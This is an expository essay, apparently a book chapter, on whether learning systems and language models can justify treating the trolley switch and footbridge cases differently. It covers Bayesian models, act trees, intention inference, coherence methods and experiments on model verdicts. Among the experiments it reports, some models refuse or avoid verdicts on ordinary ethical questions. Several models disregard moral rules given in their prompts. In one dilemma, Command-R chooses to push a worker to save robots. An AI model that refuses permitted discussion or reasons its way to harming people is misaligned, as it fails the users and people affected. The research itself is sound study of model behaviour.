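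Under the "real distinction" hypothesis, diverting scores 1.39, pushing scores −0.85, and people report both correctly. Under the "bias" hypothesis, both acts score 1.39, but a bias term of −2.24 distorts people's answers about pushing. Both hypotheses predict approval rates of 80 percent for diverting and 30 percent for pushing. If other surveys found 81 and 51 percent, the learner could adjust the score for pushing under the first hypothesis or the bias term under the second, and both would still fit perfectly.

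Bayes' rule says that

posterior odds = prior odds × P(answers | distinction) ÷ P(answers | bias).

If the bias term can take any value, and the two hypotheses use the same prior distribution over the two approval rates, the last two probabilities are equal for every possible set of answers. A learner that starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of a real distinction will therefore keep those odds however many answers it sees. The Bayesian information criterion does not separate the hypotheses either, because each has two numbers to fit.

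The direction of the bias is equally uncertain. Under a third hypothesis, both acts score −0.85 and people are too lenient about diverting the trolley, as Thomson came to think. With a bias of +2.24 on the switch case, this hypothesis fits the answers just as well. So even a learner that was certain the cases are morally alike could not tell from these answers whether to permit both acts or forbid both.

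A designer could break the tie by limiting the bias term. If she assumed that bias never changes an approval rate by more than 20 points, a 50-point difference would show that at least part of the distinction is real. But the learner would be relying on her assumption, and the answers about these two cases could not confirm it.

Further cases can help if each hypothesis has to explain several of them with the same number. The table shows what four simple hypotheses predict for approval in the trapdoor case and in the collision case, where the agent knocks a man off a footbridge while running to a switch. The predictions assume that each hypothesis was first fitted to approval rates of 80 percent for the switch and 30 percent for the footbridge.

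| Explanation of the split | Trapdoor | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against any harm by personal force | 80 | 30 |
| Bias against using someone by personal force | 80 | 80 |
| Bias against using someone | 30 | 80 |
| Using someone really is worse | 30 | 80 |

Actual ratings are less clear-cut. Greene and colleagues found that personal force did not lower ratings when the harm was a side effect, which counts against the first explanation. They and others also found that people judge the trapdoor more leniently than the push but more harshly than the diversion, so neither force nor use alone explains the ratings. The last two explanations make the same predictions about every case, so more verdicts can show that people respond to the use of a person, but not whether they are right to. And if the designer allows a new bias term for each new case, verdicts can't rule out even the first two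 explanations.

To separate the last two, the designer needs cases where she already knows the right answer. She might look for acts that use a person without wronging him, such as standing behind a large man to get out of the wind. If people disapproved of these by ten points more than they should, she could treat ten points of the footbridge difference as bias. This assumes that the bias is the same size when somebody dies. Also, if people did not object to harmless use, a critic could still say they are biased only about harmful use.

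The more specific claim that haste causes the bias is easier to test. If it were true, people should distinguish the cases less after thinking about them, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that reflection made people judge the push more harshly. This is evidence against haste as the cause, but not against a bias that persists after reflection.

A learner could also get evidence from outcomes. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Over 13 choices, they came to rely more on whichever strategy had produced better results. A learner could similarly discover that a rule against using people prevents more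 harm than case-by-case calculation does. But it would then be judging the rule by its consequences, a standard that many defenders of the split reject. The outcomes in the trolley cases are also stipulated, so the learner could not discover anything new by observing them.

Philosophical arguments affect this calculation through the prior odds. Someone convinced by Quinn's objection to using people may start at 4 to 1 for a real distinction, and someone who finds the objection arbitrary may start at 1 to 4. As long as the bias term is free, neither person's odds will change.

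### Describing what happens in each case

A learner that keeps judging the two cases differently must also be able to represent a difference between them, which it cannot do from the numbers of deaths alone. Adding another feature may not be enough. Agrawal and colleagues began with a "Utilitarian" model of the Moral Machine data, which added up the value of the characters on each side. Their next model, "Hybrid", also included penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally.

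A penalty for intervening changes the verdicts in both trolley cases together. Suppose each life is worth one unit, so that acting gains four, and the penalty for intervening is *λ*. In a model of this kind, the probability of choosing to act is 1/(1 + e^−(4 − *λ*)). In both cases, the learner acts 88 percent of the time if *λ* is 2 and 12 percent of the time if *λ* is 6. Turning the trolley and pushing the man are both interventions, so no value of *λ* makes the learner treat the two cases differently.

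The simplest remedy is to give the two acts different names. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) uses a small survey in which pushing someone in front of the train and flipping a switch were separate options. Those at risk could be strangers, a best friend, family or a pet. The learned model's predictions resembled the survey answers, but smoothing had a noticeable effect because there was little data.

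Smoothing keeps a model from treating an option as impossible just because nobody in a small sample chose it. In one common version, the model adds one imaginary answer to each option. If there were four options and none of six people chose to push, it would estimate the probability of pushing as 1/10 instead of zero. Smoothing slightly reduces the differences between the estimates for the options, but this doesn't imply that the options are morally alike. With only a separate name for each act, the model also has no guidance about a new act, such as dropping someone through a trapdoor.

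### Mikhail's act trees

A richer description breaks each act into a sequence of events. Mikhail thinks people unconsciously represent actions this way, using something like a moral grammar. He draws each representation as an "act tree", which shows what the agent does, when each event happens, and whether the event is the agent's end, a means to it or a side effect.

In the switch case, the bystander throws the switch, which turns the train and keeps it from killing the five. That chain leads from the means to the end. The train hitting the man and his death are on a side branch, and they happen only after the five are out of danger. In the footbridge case, the agent touches the man, throws him and causes the train to hit him. All of this happens before the five are safe and is part of how the agent saves them.

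Mikhail labels these contacts as battery, a legal term for unlawful physical contact. He finds one battery in the switch case, on the side branch, and three in the footbridge case, all among the means. In both trees the death is a side effect. A rule against battery as a means forbids the push whether or not the agent intends to kill, so it avoids the problem of closeness.

The same rule forbids the trapdoor and the loop, since in both the five are saved only if the train hits the man. Most people are more lenient about the loop than this rule is. A learner could fit their answers better by counting how many batteries serve as means. The footbridge has three, the trapdoor has two if dropping the man counts as a battery, and the loop has one. These counts match the order of people's ratings, but the count is another adjustable feature and needs its own justification.

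In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) defines harmful battery by three main elements: a voluntary act, an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact, and harmful contact that results. Consent and self-defence are among the possible defences. He finds that 22 of the 25 "personal" dilemmas in Greene's early brain-scanning study describe purposeful battery or intentional homicide. Of the 19 "impersonal" dilemmas, five involve battery, and only one of those is purposeful. On his account, people first classify an act as battery and then react emotionally, so the brain scans do not show that emotion produces the verdict. Someone could accept this and still ask whether this legal category picks out what matters morally.

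Building an act tree also requires knowing what the agent is trying to do. *Presumed Innocent* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) explains that the sequence of events does not settle this. If a student raises her hand, signalling that she has a question, and hits someone who has just stood up, an observer who sees only the movements cannot tell which effect she wanted. Levine and colleagues propose that people start with a "good intention prior", meaning they presume that an agent whose act has a good and a bad effect intends only the good one. They report experiments with adults and preschool children that support this. In the switch case, the prior implies that the agent's aim is to save the five. In the footbridge case, the agent still counts as intending the collision, because he needs it to save the five.

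### Computing intention from causes

Someone still has to draw the tree. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives a procedure for computing which effects an agent intends. It describes a case as an influence diagram, a network with nodes for decisions, events and how much the agent values each result, and arrows showing which nodes affect which others. The model finds the plan with the highest expected value, then looks for the smallest sets of nodes whose removal would change that plan. In the model, the agent intends what those nodes represent.

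In the switch case, suppose saving the five is worth 5 to the agent, killing the one is worth −1, and the effort of throwing the switch is worth −0.1. Throwing the switch is then worth 3.9, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without the nodes for hitting and killing the one man, throwing the switch is worth 4.9 and the agent still throws it, so his death is a side effect. Without the nodes for the five instead, throwing it is worth −1.1 and she leaves the switch alone, so she intends to save them.

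In the loop case, without the collision, throwing the switch would save nobody, so the agent would not throw it. Under the model, she therefore intends the collision. If the man were hit but survived, she would still throw the switch, so she does not intend his death. This test is close to Thomson's, which imagines that the person vanishes, but it distinguishes the collision from the death. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not model the footbridge case, but by the same reasoning the agent there intends the collision and not the death.

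They also proposed a formula to predict how permissible people would find an act. It gives a weight of 0.8 to a score that falls as intended harm becomes more likely, and 0.2 to a score that rises with the net number of lives saved. For an agent who saves four more lives than she takes, the formula gives 0.87 if she certainly intends no harm and 0.16 if she certainly does. These figures closely resemble the 89 and 11 percent that Hauser and colleagues found for the switch and footbridge cases.

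The formula yields this split only if an intended collision counts as intended harm. If only an intended death counts, all the cases get 0.87, and the learner moves toward treating them all as permissible. If the collision counts, the loop case also gets 0.16, though most people in the surveys approved of turning the trolley there. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the side track and the loop only by the direction of the difference, not its size, and fitted the weights to other cases, so they did not design the numbers to match how people judge the loop case.

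Those other cases all had the layout of the switch case. The 100 participants judged 11 arrangements with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on the tracks. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97. When the agent turned the trolley away from one stranger and onto two, participants often inferred that he wanted to kill the two. If the person he saved was his brother instead, they inferred that he valued loved ones more.

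The model explains this as an inference about desires. It starts with a low probability that the agent wants anyone dead and updates it by Bayes' rule based on what he does. An agent who cares about every life equally has no reason to sacrifice two people to save one, so making that choice is evidence of malice. People who say the agent intended to kill in such a case may therefore be reasoning sensibly about him, and not just expressing disapproval of the act.

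The model also evaluates whole plans. In another case, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Turning the trolley towards the five looks terrible as a single act, but the model infers that an agent who throws the first switch also intends to throw the second, so that nobody dies. It can therefore treat the first step as permissible.

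These representations also change which rules are short. Suppose a learner's vocabulary has 16 features, so that naming one takes four bits. If "the person's body stops the trolley" is among them, the learner can state the exception for the footbridge in four bits. If it has to build that feature from five others, it needs 20. With approval rates of 80 percent for the switch and 30 percent for the footbridge, the exception saves an average of about 0.19 bits in encoding each answer. The total saving therefore matches the length of the exception after about 21 answers with the first vocabulary and 105 with the second. If the second vocabulary also has a feature for personal force, the learner can fit both cases with a four-bit exception based on that feature instead. A simplicity prior will then favour this rule, and the learner will condemn the push and approve of the trapdoor.

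## What trained systems do with the pair

In the 2000s, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to label short descriptions of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable. Each description named the agent, the victim and the act, and often added a motive, such as self-defence or revenge, or a consequence. Guarini gave the networks labelled examples but no moral rules. Training adjusted their internal connections until their answers matched the labels, and they could then classify most of the new combinations he tried.

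Some particularists hoped that networks like these would show how people can judge cases well without principles. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises doubts about this. He is interested in standards short and simple enough for a person to understand, including "contributory" ones, which identify features that count for or against an act without settling the verdict. He treats such standards as attempts to describe how cases can be alike. For example, a contributory standard might hold that using someone's body to stop a trolley always counts against a plan, even if saving enough lives could outweigh it.

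A network trained on labels also learns any mistakes in them. People can look for these mistakes by comparing contrast cases, which differ in one feature but have different labels. Someone who finds such a pair changes one of the labels if that feature can't justify the difference. An ordinary classifier never does this itself, so a person or another program has to find the pairs. The footbridge and trapdoor cases fit this definition of a contrast pair better than the switch and footbridge cases do.

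### How the wording changes the verdicts

Language models learn from far more text than Guarini's networks did, including decades of writing about trolley problems. Nobody gives them a short list of features, so researchers usually study their verdicts by asking questions and counting the answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl did this in 2025 with two OpenAI models. The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, approved of pushing the man in 40 percent of its responses. GPT-4o, which does not reason first, never approved. The researchers asked whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian.

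The earlier test used only one wording for each case. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* repeats it with four models from 2024 and 2025 and varies the wording. The original prompt names the Trolley Problem and includes the question "Should I pull the lever?" A second version keeps the question but describes the situation in full instead of naming it. A third names the problem again but changes the question to whether the act is morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of 100 answers that approved of each act.

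| Model | Divert, original | Divert, described | Divert, "permissible" | Push, original | Push, described | Push, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

With the original wording, GPT-4o usually gave no verdict on diverting the trolley. It refused to answer in 21 percent of its responses and discussed the problem without choosing in 48 percent. It said no in only 17 percent, so although it seems to reject both acts, it seldom rejected diverting outright. Once the prompt described the case, GPT-4o always approved of diverting and never of pushing. This split is sharper than in any of the human surveys, including the early one where 89 percent approved of diverting and 11 percent of pushing.

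GPT-4o-mini's answers could mislead a researcher in the other direction. Asked whether the act is permissible, it approved of both acts almost every time, as if it followed a single rule about saving more lives. Asked whether the user should act, it almost never approved of the push. These answers are compatible, because "should" is a more demanding standard than "permissible". They may also partly reflect a tendency to answer yes. In another version of the switch question, where "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still answered yes 91 percent of the time. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the model readily answered no to pushing under the other wordings.

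The reasoning models approved of the push more often than GPT-4o under every wording, but the gap varied widely. For o3, approval fell from 43 percent when the prompt described the case to 9 percent when it named the case and asked about permissibility. Refusals do not explain the fall, since the figures without them are 61 and 9 percent. Naming the case may have prompted a standard answer that o3 had learned, or the word "permissible" may have made it stricter. No version of the footbridge prompt both described the case and asked about permissibility, so we cannot separate these explanations.

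GPT-4o approved of diverting the trolley in 30 percent of its answers on 5 March 2026 and in 14 percent on 14 March, with the same prompt and the same version of the model. Himmelreich, who ran the tests, suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. Anyone testing whether training has changed a model's verdicts would therefore need to test the original and retrained models at the same time.

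### What the loop case adds

A model that approves of diverting and rejects pushing could be following any of several distinctions. The loop case helps tell them apart, because the agent throws a switch but needs the man's body to stop the trolley. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models all three cases and 97 other scenarios. Each model answered every scenario three times in an "instant" mode and three times in a mode that let it reason first.

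All five models permitted the diversion. In instant mode, they divided into three groups on the other two cases:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rejected both the loop and the push, as a rule against using a person as a means would.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 accepted the loop and rejected the push, as most people in the early surveys did.
- Gemini 3 Flash accepted all three acts.

The models' reasons fit this grouping fairly well. On the switch case, GPT-5.5 mentioned that the worker on the side track is not a means to saving the others in the same direct way as in some other trolley cases. Claude, explaining its verdict on the footbridge, distinguished redirecting an existing threat from using someone. Both models named a difference that could support their two verdicts. DeepSeek instead gave a separate principle for each case: for the switch, that an action is right if it maximises overall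 utility, and for the footbridge, that using someone merely as a means is wrong whatever the consequences. Its two verdicts are compatible, but its principles contradict each other about the push. Many of the people Hauser and colleagues questioned had the same difficulty.

Three answers to one wording are weak evidence about any single verdict. But Madur also reworded ten other scenarios and found that each model changed its verdict on at most one of them. These models are newer than the four from OpenAI. The rewordings were also meant to preserve the meaning, whereas asking what is permissible differs from asking what someone should do.

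Having the models reason before answering changed few verdicts. Claude and Gemini each changed their verdict on one scenario in 100, and the other three models on six to nine. Reasoning ended the models' unanimity in four scenarios, but not in the switch case. In the 21 scenarios that had divided the models, including the loop and the footbridge, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. That rise would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so for some models this was hardly a test of reasoning.

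A more serious problem is that the training text of all five models almost certainly includes discussions of these cases. A model could judge the two cases differently because it has learned a distinction it would apply to new situations, or because philosophers' verdicts on these stories are common in its training text. Madur warns that memory may explain much of the agreement on easy scenarios. It is less likely to explain the disagreement over the loop, where philosophers also disagree, but the models could still have learned different sides of the published debate. A better test would keep the causal structure of the cases and change everything else in the story.

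### Telling a model to minimise harm

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, including some about lifeboats, surgeons and burning buildings. Some prompts gave the model no guidance, while others gave it an ordered list of moral rules to follow strictly. One list put minimising harm to humans first, which requires the agent to push the man off the bridge in the footbridge case.

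All ten models threw the switch in more than 90 percent of runs. Nine of them chose not to push in more than half of their runs, even with instructions that required them to push. They were even less willing to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or to kill a healthy patient for organs, although each of these acts also sacrificed one person to save five. So giving these models a simple rule that covered all the cases did not make them treat the cases alike.

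Singh and colleagues think this happens because safety training rewards models for avoiding answers that resemble harm, and the resulting habit overrides the rules in the prompt. The pattern also fits a model that has learned a moral distinction and keeps to it under pressure. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same models before and after safety training. They could also test cases where someone uses a person harmlessly, or where a harmful side effect sounds violent. A model with a habit of avoiding violent language should reject the second kind of case, but a model following a rule against harmful use should not.

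Some failures to follow the rules did not come from reluctance to cause harm. In one dilemma, a fire threatens four prototype robots, and the agent can save them by pushing a maintenance worker off a ledge. Command-R 7B had instructions to put human safety first, but chose to push the worker. The justification in its output was that the robots could help rescue humans in the future. A model that reasons this badly may also reject the footbridge push for a reason unrelated to the difference between the two cases.

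Another possible cause is a bias towards inaction. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found that training language models to be chatbots can make them favour omissions in moral dilemmas. Like the penalty for intervening in the Moral Machine models, such a bias would affect both trolley cases, so it can't explain why these models throw the switch so readily and refuse to push. (The scoring adds a little to the appearance of inaction, because a refusal to answer counts as letting the five die. This matters mainly for GPT-OSS 20B, which refused 19 percent of all prompts.)

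Models also seem to agree more than people do about diverting the trolley. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models from six developers a set of scenarios from a popular website. Every model diverted the trolley from five people onto one, as did 73 percent of the website's visitors. Every model also diverted it when that would kill four people to save five, as did 68 percent of visitors. So a model can give the majority verdict on both cases and still poorly reflect how much people disagree. A model meant to predict people's answers needs to represent the minority who would leave the switch alone.

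The same website asked whether visitors would turn the trolley onto themselves, and 38 percent said they would. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35 percent would sacrifice a stranger but not themselves, a combination Thomson came to condemn in 2008. Every model chose both sacrifices. This is not much evidence that the models follow a stricter moral standard, since they have no lives to lose.

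### Stated reasons and internal activity

Verdicts alone don't make clear what a model is responding to, so some researchers study the reasons models give. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. They asked models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological.

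Models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding and mostly consequentialist ones when they explained a decision already made. If the same is true of trolley cases, a researcher who asks a model to explain its verdict on the footbridge case may get a different type of reason from one who reads the reasoning the model produced before its verdict.

The 16 types are also of limited use for the trolley pair. The deontological ones include treating people equally, saving the vulnerable and following the law, but none is about using someone as a means or intending harm. This hardly matters in the car dilemmas, because the car harms whoever is in its way and doesn't use anyone as a means. But a model could be very consequentialist by this measure and still refuse to push someone off the footbridge.

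In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model with a tool that lists the neurons most active during a response and attaches a description to each. Neurons whose descriptions contain words such as "moral", "harm" or "duty" made up 5.19 percent of those listed for each of the switch and footbridge prompts. The largest groups of active neurons were also similar, and for both prompts they concerned subjects such as medicine and trains more than ethics.

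The model may still represent the two acts differently. Two prompts can activate the same share of ethics-related neurons without activating the same neurons, and a distinction between means and side effects might depend on neurons whose descriptions are about physical contact or causes. Dasdan and colleagues collected only one response to each prompt in each of the tool's two views. They call the study observational, since they did not change any neuron's activity to see whether the verdict changed. To show that the model relies on some feature, a researcher would have to suppress the neurons that represent it and find that the model then judged the push more like the diversion.

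Their other prompts included 15 versions of the problem in which the agent could send the trolley onto the side track with a lever, a crowbar, a bribe, a lie to the conductor, a hypnotic command and so on. Llama recommended acting in 11 of them, including those with the lie and the bribe, and gave no definite answer in the other four. A general objection to wrongful means therefore doesn't seem to guide it. In all 15 versions, the one person is on the side track, and nobody needs that person's body to stop the trolley.

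### Scoring a set of verdicts for coherence

None of these experiments rewarded the models for fitting their verdicts together. In the 1990s, the philosopher Paul Thagard designed networks with that goal. Each unit stands for a proposition, such as "capital punishment is wrong". A positive link joins two propositions that fit together, and the network satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. It satisfies a negative link by accepting one proposition and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight, and the network searches for the set of accepted propositions that satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

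We can apply this to the trolley pair. Suppose people's approval of diverting has a weight of 3, and their disapproval of pushing has a weight of 2. A positive link of weight *a* joins "diverting is permissible" to "pushing is permissible". The totals are then:

- 5 for keeping both usual verdicts
- 3 + *a* for permitting both acts
- 2 + *a* for forbidding both

The network keeps the usual verdicts if *a* is below 2 and classifies both acts as permissible if *a* is above 2. If the first two weights were swapped, a strong link would make it classify both as impermissible. The verdicts therefore depend on numbers that somebody has to choose.

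Guarini (2003), in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, makes this a central objection to Thagard. Thagard admitted that he had no procedure for setting the weights and hoped that discussion would lead people to a common set of constraints. Guarini replies that people who agree on every past case may still have weights that give different answers to the next one. In the example, one designer sets *a* at 0.5 and another sets it at 1.5, and both keep the split between diverting and pushing. If they then consider the two loop cases, where people's verdicts differ less, and give each verdict a weight of 1, their networks give different results. The first still distinguishes the cases, since 2 is more than 1.5, while the second treats them alike, since 2.5 is more than 2.

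Guarini also shows that a designer can increase coherence by restating a principle. "Minimise deaths" implies that the bystander should push the man. So does "minimise deaths on railways", which follows from the first principle and adds no new reason. If each principle is linked to the verdict separately, the same reason counts twice. A learner that counts links could approve of the push because its designer listed one idea in several forms.

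Newer methods let a language model supply most of the connections itself. Internal Coherence Maximization, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a set of unlabelled examples and searches for labels that the model finds mutually predictable. The developers then train the model on those labels. The method scores a labelled set *D* by

*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P*(*D*) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label when shown all the others. *I*(*D*) is the number of pairs of labels that break a consistency rule, and *α* sets the weight of predictability relative to these violations. The search starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes a label for an example and usually keeps it only if the score improves.

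People write the consistency rules. The rules in the original work were logical ones, for example that two different final answers to the same mathematical problem cannot both be correct. No such rule applies to the trolley pair, because the usual verdicts contradict each other only if the equivalence claim is true. The pair adds to *I*(*D*) only if a designer writes a rule that the two cases must have the same label. That rule would put the equivalence claim into the objective, so the method could not provide evidence for the claim.

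Suppose a model gives each of the usual verdicts a probability of 90 percent given the other. Keeping both contributes 2 ln 0.9, or about −0.21, to *P*(*D*). If the label for pushing changes to "permissible", its probability is only 10 percent. Suppose the probability of the label for diverting then rises to 95 percent, because the model predicts that anyone who permits the push will also permit the diversion. The contribution is now ln 0.1 + ln 0.95, or about −2.35. Without a rule that links the cases, the method keeps the usual verdicts because they score higher. Such a rule subtracts one point from the score for keeping them, so the method treats the cases alike only if *α* is below about 0.47.

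The rule also wouldn't determine which verdict the method should change. If the model assigns the same 95 percent probability to someone who forbids the diversion also forbidding the push, forbidding both acts scores exactly as well as permitting both. The method would need labels on other cases to choose between them.

A learner scored on how predictable its labels are could also raise its score by calling every act impermissible, because identical labels are easy to predict. Consistency rules help prevent this in mathematics, where calling every answer correct would break them. Moral cases have few comparable rules that everyone accepts. If coherence training made a model reject both trolley acts, its developers would need to check whether it had simply become more inclined to reject everything.

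None of the model experiments described here tested the pair before and after coherence training. A useful comparison would add the loop and trapdoor cases, several wordings of each case, and some ordinary acts that almost everyone permits. If training made the model treat the push like the trapdoor but still distinguish both from the diversion, it would have removed only the influence of personal force. If the model came to treat all four cases alike while its other verdicts stayed sensible, it would also have dropped the distinction between means and side effects. The comparison would also need versions of the cases without trolleys, since the model might only have learned a new answer to a famous question.

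### Correcting the human judgments

Developers could instead try to improve the judgments that a model learns from. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg proposed a way to do this in 2021, using the allocation of donated kidneys as their example. They would first ask people which features of patients should and should not affect who receives a kidney. Next, they would have people choose between particular patients, and they would build a model of those choices. Finally, they would correct the model for common sources of error, which they identify as ignorance, confusion and bias.

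This procedure works best when a feature affects people's choices but they say it should not. For example, if the patients' race affected people's choices but the same people said that race should not count, the designer could remove its effect without relying on a moral view that they reject. Personal force in the trolley cases may be similar, but the use of a person as a means is different. Over half the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested said that killing as a means is worse, so a designer following the procedure would have no clear permission to remove the effect of that feature.

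Confusion is harder to correct than bias because the designer has to know what a clear-headed person would think. Someone might permit the diversion and forbid the push because she has not noticed that each would kill one person and save five. The designer could point this out and ask again. If her verdicts stayed the same, the designer would need a further argument for treating them as confused.

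Developers also have to decide what a model should do when an argument conflicts with a firm intuition. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, and to remain uncertain among moral views instead of adopting one fixed framework. This approach is close to reflective equilibrium, and it allows a model to keep or revise a verdict it cannot yet explain.

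The constitution allows a model to reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but asks it to act conventionally by default. If an argument's conclusion seriously conflicts with values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, the model should suspect the argument even if every step looks valid. A model that followed this advice could argue that the two trolley cases are equivalent and still refuse to help someone push a man off a bridge. The advice protects against persuasive but mistaken arguments, but it would also make a model slow to act on a sound criticism of a common prejudice.
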